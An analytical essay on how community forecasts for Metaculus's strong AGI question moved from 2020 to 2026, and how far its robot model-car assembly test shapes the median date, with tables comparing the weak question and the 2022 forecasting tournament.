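| A robot that reliably washes dishes and puts them away at near-human speed | Apparently not |
| Tesla's self-driving system makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Depends on figures that Tesla would have to publish |

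The concessions look right, since two milestones were enough to lose the bet. In the other rows, milestones often stay open for reasons other than ability, such as a faulty answer key or a missing score. Of the seven, the dishwashing robot is the milestone most clearly still open because machines can't yet do the task.

That supports the view that robots are the slow part, but doing dishes is a different task from building a model car. The bet required an error rate below 1% and at most 20% more time than a person takes, and it ruled out precisely pre-programmed movements. The car has much smaller parts, but someone could reasonably expect robots to manage it before the dishes, since a laboratory can work slowly and attempt the kit any number of times.

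The argument under the bet offer was partly about whether AI would gain physical and mental abilities at the same time. Barnett and Besiroglu's side found it baffling that AGI could be close while robots still couldn't wash dishes. The person whose post they were answering replied that driving and handling objects depend on video modelling and control problems that seem unrelated to symbolic intelligence. So far the evidence supports that reply, because AI reached the olympiad's gold standard while robots were still struggling with furniture. The car test therefore probably depends less on the other tests than Barnett's side assumed in 2022, which moves the joint chance closer to the figure that treats the tests as independent.

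The list of milestones has no Turing test, so it is evidence that the question's author expected AI to master robotics later than exams, mathematics and programming, but not that he expected AI to master robotics later than a two-hour conversation.

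## How has the community forecast moved, and did the robot test shape it?

In 2020, the median forecast on the strong question was about 2070. It fell to April 2030 by February 2025, rose to June 2033 by October 2025, and was 8 November 2030 a year later. The robot test probably accounts for some of the time that forecasters still expect to wait, perhaps up to three years. But the largest changes seem to have followed progress in language models, even though the question's hardest test is building a model car.

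### The forecast from 2020 to 2026

Records of the early forecasts are patchy. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the median at 50 years away in 2020. Transpolitica gives a median of April 2038 in June 2022, and Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives 2040 as of 31 October that year, so the median moved slightly later over those months.

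From 2025 on, stored copies of the Metaculus pages also supply most of the quartiles. The "years away" column gives the number of years from the date of each reading to the median.

| Date of reading | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Years away | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Not given | About 2070 | Not given | 50 | 80,000 Hours |
| Jun 2022 | Not given | Apr 2038 | Not given | 16 | Transpolitica |
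| 31 Oct 2022 | Not given | 2040 | Not given | 17 to 18 | Hadshar |
| About Jan 2025 | Jun 2027 | Nov 2031 | Apr 2042 | About 7 | Metaculus |
| 22 Feb 2025 | Oct 2026 | Apr 2030 | Apr 2038 | 5.1 | Metaculus |
| 9 Aug 2025 | Nov 2027 | Jul 2032 | Dec 2041 | 6.9 | Metaculus |
| 30 Oct 2025 | Oct 2028 | Jun 2033 | Jun 2045 | 7.6 | Metaculus |
| 26 Feb 2026 | Not given | Apr 2033 | Not given | 7.1 | Longterm Wiki |
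| 15 Mar 2026 | Not given | Sep 2032 | Not given | 6.5 | Longterm Wiki |
| 20 Mar 2026 | Not given | Aug 2032 | Not given | 6.4 | Longterm Wiki |
| 20 Jun 2026 | Mar 2029 | Feb 2033 | Jun 2041 | 6.7 | Metaculus |
| 26 Oct 2026 | Mar 2028 | Nov 2030 | Oct 2036 | 4.0 | Metaculus |

Archives sometimes store an old version of a page under a later date, so two rows need checking. The copy with the November 2031 median is stored under a later date in 2025 but counts only 1,421 forecasters, against 1,499 on 22 February. Since the count normally only grows, this copy must be older than the February one. 80,000 Hours also reports that the 25% date in January 2025 was 2027, which matches the copy's lower quartile of June 2027.

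The last row matters more because it contains the largest recent change. Its October date fits the comment counts. The weak question gained 25 comments between 20 March and 20 June 2026 and another 65 by the last copy, which is plausible over four months but would be a sudden rush over one month.

Small changes in the table mean little. For example, the median moved about seven months earlier between 26 February and 15 March 2026, but by June it had moved most of the way back. Between June and October 2026 it moved 27 months earlier, which is too large a change to dismiss.

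80,000 Hours found that the 25% and 50% dates each moved two years later in the year to February 2026. In the table, the median moved three years later if measured from February 2025, and a year and a half if measured from January. The February 2025 median, which people still quote as "AGI by 2030", was unusually early.

### Why the dates moved later in 2025

A forecast can move later without anyone changing their mind about the pace of AI. Suppose a forecaster gives each year a 9.5% chance of producing the first qualifying system if none has appeared before it. The chance of seven years passing without one is 0.905⁷, or about 50%, so the forecaster's median is seven years away. Each year that passes without a qualifying system moves the median date one year later.

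Something like this could explain about half of the change in 2025, when the median moved a year and a half later in about nine months, from about January to October. The rest needs another explanation, and nobody seems to have published the forecasters' own reasons.

The number of forecasters grew from 1,499 in February 2025 to 1,741 in August, and the 242 newcomers could have moved the median later. But they are unlikely to account for the whole change. In February the community gave roughly 57% probability to dates before mid-July 2032, the August median, assuming that probability was spread evenly between the February median and upper quartile. If every forecaster counted equally and the original 1,499 had kept their views, about 228 of the 242 newcomers would have had to expect a date later than mid-July 2032. Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, so newcomers may have had more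 influence than this calculation assumes, but some of the original forecasters probably changed their minds too.

Disappointment with GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025, can explain only some of the delay. By 9 August the median was already 27 months later than in February, and few forecasters could have responded to the release within two days. Disappointment may have contributed to the further delay of 11 months by the end of October.

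Other forecasters moved in the same direction. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland worked on AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. In 2025 they moved their dates later, and in 2026 they moved them earlier again. Their forecasts are about AI that can do cognitive work and don't include an assembly test. The similar movement suggests a change of mood about AI in general, though some Metaculus forecasters may also have become more doubtful about robots.

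### Why they moved earlier in 2026

Between June and October 2026, the lower quartile moved a year earlier, the median 27 months and the upper quartile more than four and a half years, so the late end of the distribution shrank most. In June the community gave a 25% chance to dates after June 2041, and by October it gave the same chance to dates after October 2036.

The forecast most likely fell because AI had progressed faster than people expected. In October, Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compared forecasts from several groups with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts had underestimated it less. Only the leaders of AI companies had overestimated it, and only slightly. The article came out two days before the last reading, so it can hardly have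 caused the fall, but it describes the sort of evidence that forecasters had been seeing for months.

Forecasts moved earlier again in November, too late to affect the October median. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi describes how many people revised their dates after a report by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. He thinks they were mostly correcting a failure to update sooner. The milestones he discusses, full automation of AI research and of all digital tasks, don't require a robot.

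Published progress in robotics over the same four months, such as Galaxea's screw-driving and Figure's household chores, was modest. If forecasters had been thinking mainly about the model car test, these results would probably not have moved their median by more than two years.

But a forecaster who takes the car test seriously could still have moved their forecast as far. Someone who expects AI systems to take over AI research in 2027 or 2028 might expect them to solve robot control soon afterwards, so news about software could also change when they expect a system to pass the car test.

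### The gap to the weak question

The most obvious way to estimate the effect of the robot test is to compare the strong question with the weak one, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), which has no robot test. The weak question's author, Anthony, is presumably Anthony Aguirre, the Metaculus founder.

Forecasts on the weak question also fell quickly in the early years. The Decoder, a news site about AI, reported a median of January 2026, down from October 2042 a year earlier. The article must have appeared between November 2022 and mid-2023, because the median was still 2028 at the end of October 2022 and was no longer 2042 by June 2022.

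Metaculus's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* had a median forecast of 12 November 2027 when 1,516 people had forecast. By 21 December 2024, with 1,554 forecasters, the median was 11 December 2026. By 18 July 2025 it was 2 May 2027.

| Reading | Weak question | Strong question | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jun 2022 | Oct 2028 | Apr 2038 | 9.5 |
| 31 Oct 2022 | 2028 | 2040 | About 12 |
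| Dec 2024 and Feb 2025 | 11 Dec 2026 | 4 Apr 2030 | 3.3 |
| Jul and Aug 2025 | 2 May 2027 | Jul 2032 | 5.2 |
| 30 Oct 2025 | 17 Oct 2027 | Jun 2033 | 5.7 |
| 20 Mar 2026 | 11 Apr 2028 | Aug 2032 | 4.3 |
| 20 Jun 2026 | 23 Jun 2028 | Feb 2033 | 4.6 |
| 26 Oct 2026 | 3 Sep 2027 | 8 Nov 2030 | 3.2 |

The gap shrank from 5.7 years to 3.2 in the year to October 2026, but this may only have reversed an earlier rise, so it doesn't necessarily mean that forecasters had become less worried about the robot. The gap had been about 3.3 years in the winter of 2024–25, though that figure compares copies of the two questions taken two months apart. Using the strong question's January median instead of its February one would make it 5 years.

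When every date moves closer, a gap measured in years also tends to shrink. In October 2025 the weak median was 2.0 years away and the strong one 7.6, or 3.9 times as far. In October 2026 they were 0.85 and 4.0 years away, or 4.7 times as far. Measured by this ratio, the strong question's extra difficulty grew slightly. Neither measure is clearly the right one. The difference in years is more relevant if forecasters think the robot test adds a fixed amount of engineering work after the other tests, and the ratio is more relevant if they think all progress is speeding up together.

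The questions differ in more than the car. The weak question has an easier Turing test, pronoun puzzles, SAT mathematics and an Atari game in place of the two-hour conversation, MMLU, APPS and the Ferrari. Some of the gap must come from the harder Turing test. The two groups of forecasters also differ, although they probably overlap a lot.

Still, the gap between the two medians gives a rough upper limit on how much the car test delays the strong question's forecast. Without the car, the strong question's tests would probably still be harder than the weak question's, mainly because of the conversation, so its median would still be later. In that case, the car adds no more than the whole gap, which was 3.2 years in October 2026. The limit would fail if forecasters expected the Atari game to take longer to pass than any of the strong question's tests except the car. That seems unlikely, but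 developers have little commercial reason to run the game.

Metaculus could measure the effect much better by asking the same forecasters for a second date with the car test left out.

Metaculus also has a question on when robots that can build a computer, a task similar to the car test, will be on sale. In June 2026 its median forecast was two and a half years earlier than the strong question's. Anyone who held both views would have to think that assembling the Ferrari was much harder than building a computer, or that something other than robotics would delay the general system. But only 19 people had answered the robot question.

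### What reasons do forecasters give?

Metaculus lets users attach "key factors" to a question, which are developments that would move the date, and vote on how important they are. Longterm Wiki's copy of 15 March 2026 has eight of the strong question's ten factors. A war between China and Taiwan had 84 votes, and strong regulation of AI companies by the US government had 52. The others had far fewer:

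- AI companies failing to get funding (16)
- AI agents that reliably complete chains of more than 50 steps (10)
- someone solving the alignment problem, meaning how to make AI pursue the goals that people intend (8)
- delays to power supplies and chip exports (7)
- good US policy on AI safety (7)
- AI applying what it has learned to unfamiliar situations (1)

The list doesn't mention robots, but it doesn't mention the conversation, the exam or the programming problems either. It mostly covers outside events that could speed AI up or slow it down. A forecaster might have thought hard about the model Ferrari when setting a date and still have voted for Taiwan as the factor most likely to change it. The absence of robots from the list is therefore only weak evidence that forecasters ignore the robot test.

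The feature also has quality problems. The page marks a loss of funding as making the date earlier and reliable agents as making it later, the reverse of what one would expect. On the weak question in October 2025, the second most popular factor among those displayed, with 22 votes, was presumably a joke about an AI becoming a student at an arts university in Vienna.

Metaculus users did raise the physical difficulty on the computer-building question, where precision is the first factor listed. So they think about it when the title is about robots, but "the first general AI system" brings other things to mind.

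The fullest written explanations come from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose teams had to give reasons for their forecasts. One team, quoted by Hadshar, reported that the Metaculus date for AGI had fallen by 15 years in a few months, to 2042. It attributed the fall to new models such as GPT-3, LaMDA, DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion. These models generate text or images, so they showed a lot of progress towards passing the exam, somewhat less towards the conversation test and very little towards the robot test. If the team was right about the cause, forecasters moved the date by 15 years because of models that had nothing to do with robots, even though the question includes a robot test.

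### The 2022 tournament, which had no robot test

The tournament's question about "advanced AI" is a natural comparison because it kept three of Barnett's tests almost unchanged and replaced the car test with *Montezuma's Revenge*, the Atari game from the weak question.

The tournament's superforecasters used a definition without the robot test, though 80,000 Hours says they used the same definition as Metaculus. It says the same about Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters who published AGI dates in January 2023. But according to Hadshar, Samotsvety was forecasting a system that could pass an adversarial Turing test against a top-5% human with access to experts, a definition that also has no robot test.

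| Forecasters | Robot test? | Median | Further detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters, 32 to 34 people | No | 2060 | 90% interval 2035 to 2120 |
| All tournament experts, 23 or 24 people | No | 2046 | 90% interval 2029 to 2097 |
| AI experts among them, 9 people | No | 2046 | 90% interval 2029 to 2100 |
| Metaculus, strong question | Yes | 2040 | As of 31 October 2022 |
| Metaculus, weak question | No | 2028 | As of 31 October 2022 |
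| Samotsvety | No | About 2042 | 31% by 2030, 63% by 2050 |

Samotsvety did not give a median, so the figure of 2042 comes from drawing a straight line between its probabilities for 2030 and 2050. It could be out by several years.

The choice of forecasters affected the median far more than the robot test did. Removing the robot test can only make a question easier, and the Atari game is surely easier for AI than the Ferrari test. If the same people had answered all the questions consistently, the tournament's median would have fallen between the weak question's 2028 and the strong question's 2040. Instead, the experts' median was six years later than Metaculus's strong median, and the superforecasters' was twenty years later.

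The teams disagreed about how much to trust Metaculus. One team argued for longer timelines partly because it thought Metaculus was biased towards early dates for AI. Another thought the Metaculus community had a solid record and deserved some deference. 80,000 Hours leans towards the first view and suspects the site attracts people unusually interested in AI.

Four months of discussion didn't produce a shared view either. The spread of the superforecasters' median dates shrank by 38% during the tournament, but the spread among the AI experts grew by 35%. There were only nine AI experts, so a couple of changed forecasts could have caused that increase.

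The superforecasters' dates are a poor guide to when systems will pass the tests. They predate ChatGPT, and 80,000 Hours notes that these forecasters had already been wrong about how fast companies would increase the computing used in training.

### Do forecasters follow the criteria?

Many people treat the strong question as a forecast of AGI, whatever AGI means to them. Many forecasters may do the same, and answer "when will we have AGI?" without thinking much about whether a robot can assemble a model car. If so, the robot test may have little effect on the median forecast, however hard the test is.

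There are some signs that forecasters answer with their own idea of AGI in mind rather than a question's written terms. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's history of its members' forecasts, includes one that Kokotajlo made on Metaculus in 2018. He gave a 30% chance that machines would reach parity with human intelligence by 2040. The Project notes that the question's written terms might be met before its own, more demanding idea of AGI, but that Kokotajlo was then reading the question as something close to that idea. He is an expert who works with such definitions, and less careful forecasters have probably done this more often. However, this is one person's forecast on a different Metaculus question, made two years before the question on the first general AI system opened.

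Readers also confuse the definitions. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* places Metaculus on a chart with researchers such as Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt, who were forecasting the automation of mental work. A system could automate every office job and still fail the robot test, which requires physical assembly.

It is harder to tell which way this would push the date. Forecasters who leave out the car would give earlier dates than the criteria justify, but many people's idea of AGI is more demanding than Barnett's list in other ways. 80,000 Hours calls the definition too strict because it includes robotics and too lax because it doesn't require long independent projects or new scientific insights. A forecaster who adds those requirements and drops the car might give a later date or an earlier one.

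A Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, covers the second half of this criticism. Its creator will settle it based on whether they feel comfortable calling the system that resolves the strong question AGI. Only about seven traders took part, and they put the chance that the question is too weak at 76%.

Forecasters do have a reason to read the criteria, because Metaculus scores them on how the question resolves under its written conditions. A person who ignores the robot test will lose points to someone who accounts for it. That incentive works well when a question resolves within a month, but forecasters may wait many years for a final score on this one, and until then careless forecasters will see nothing on the site showing that they are wrong.

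The gap between the two questions is better evidence that definitions matter. If forecasters gave their personal AGI date to both, the medians would be about the same, but they have always been at least about three years apart. Even this isn't conclusive, because the titles alone, "weakly general" and "general", would lead someone who had read neither set of criteria to give different dates.

A third Metaculus question, on how many months will pass between the first weakly general AI and the first superintelligent one, makes the literal reading more plausible. Its median in October 2026 was 28.1 months. Adding that to the weak question's date gives January 2030, ten months before the strong question's median. A year earlier, the third question's median was 32.8 months, and the same sum gave July 2030, almost three years before the strong question's median at the time.

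Taken at face value, the community's forecasts put superintelligence before the strong question's "general AI system". That order is absurd if "general AI system" means a forecaster's own idea of AGI, because superintelligence would surely include it. It makes some sense if the forecasters had in mind a very capable program that still lacked a robot able to build the model Ferrari, or whose developers hadn't run a two-hour Turing test.

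The sum is rough because medians don't add exactly. The superintelligence forecast has a long late tail, with a quarter of the probability beyond 117 months, so the combined median is probably later than January 2030. The superintelligence question also had only 357 forecasters, compared with about 1,900 on the strong question, and the two groups may disagree.

The tournament provides a cleaner comparison because the same people answered two differently worded questions. The superforecasters' median date for a system that could pass all four tests was 2060. In a survey shortly after the tournament, they gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, defined as cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labour or change the world as profoundly. If they had been forecasting their own idea of AGI both times, regardless of the wording, their answers should have been much closer. They evidently thought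 a system could pass all four tests long before it could replace workers.

But the survey didn't reward accuracy, and its answers weren't very consistent. About 26% of the superforecasters put AGI by 2070 at 50% or more, while about 38% agreed that AGI would arise by the end of 2072. Some of the difference between 2060 and the 13% must be noise of this kind. The tournament's forecasters also wrote out their reasons in teams, which would have made them read the criteria more carefully than someone entering a forecast on Metaculus.

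The Metaculus median probably mixes forecasts that apply the question's criteria literally with forecasts that apply them more loosely. If so, the robot test moves the median less than it moves the forecasts of people who take the test seriously. For example, if it adds five years to the dates of half the community and nothing to the rest, the median will move by about two or three years.

### What November 2030 implies about the car

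One system must meet all four tests, so the median forecast of 8 November 2030 implies at least a 50% chance that each test, including the car, will be met by then. The lower quartile of 26 March 2028 implies at least a 25% chance that a system able to build the car will exist by that date, 17 months after the October reading.

The implied chances for the car are higher if the other tests are uncertain. If forecasters gave an 80% chance that one system would meet the other three tests by November 2030, independently of the car, they would need to give the car 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%. For March 2028, with a 60% chance for the other three, the car would need about 42%.

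The routes that don't require a demonstration loosen this only a little. They allow the chance of an actual demonstration by November 2030 to be below 50%, but a committee that interpreted "equivalent" generously would help more than one that merely skipped the test.

Given what robots could do in October 2026, a 50% chance by late 2030 is optimistic but defensible, because four years is a long time in this field and a single success is enough. The 25% chance by March 2028 is much harder to defend. The closest published result was still the simplified IKEA chair, which the robot failed to finish more than half the time.

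Some forecasters may expect AI to speed up robotics research dramatically in 2027, or expect a lenient committee. Others are probably not thinking about the car at all, which is the simplest explanation for such an early lower quartile. Forecasters who expect a long wait for robots would mostly affect the later end of the distribution. The upper quartile is October 2036, so the forecast gives a 25% chance that no single system will have met all four tests by then.
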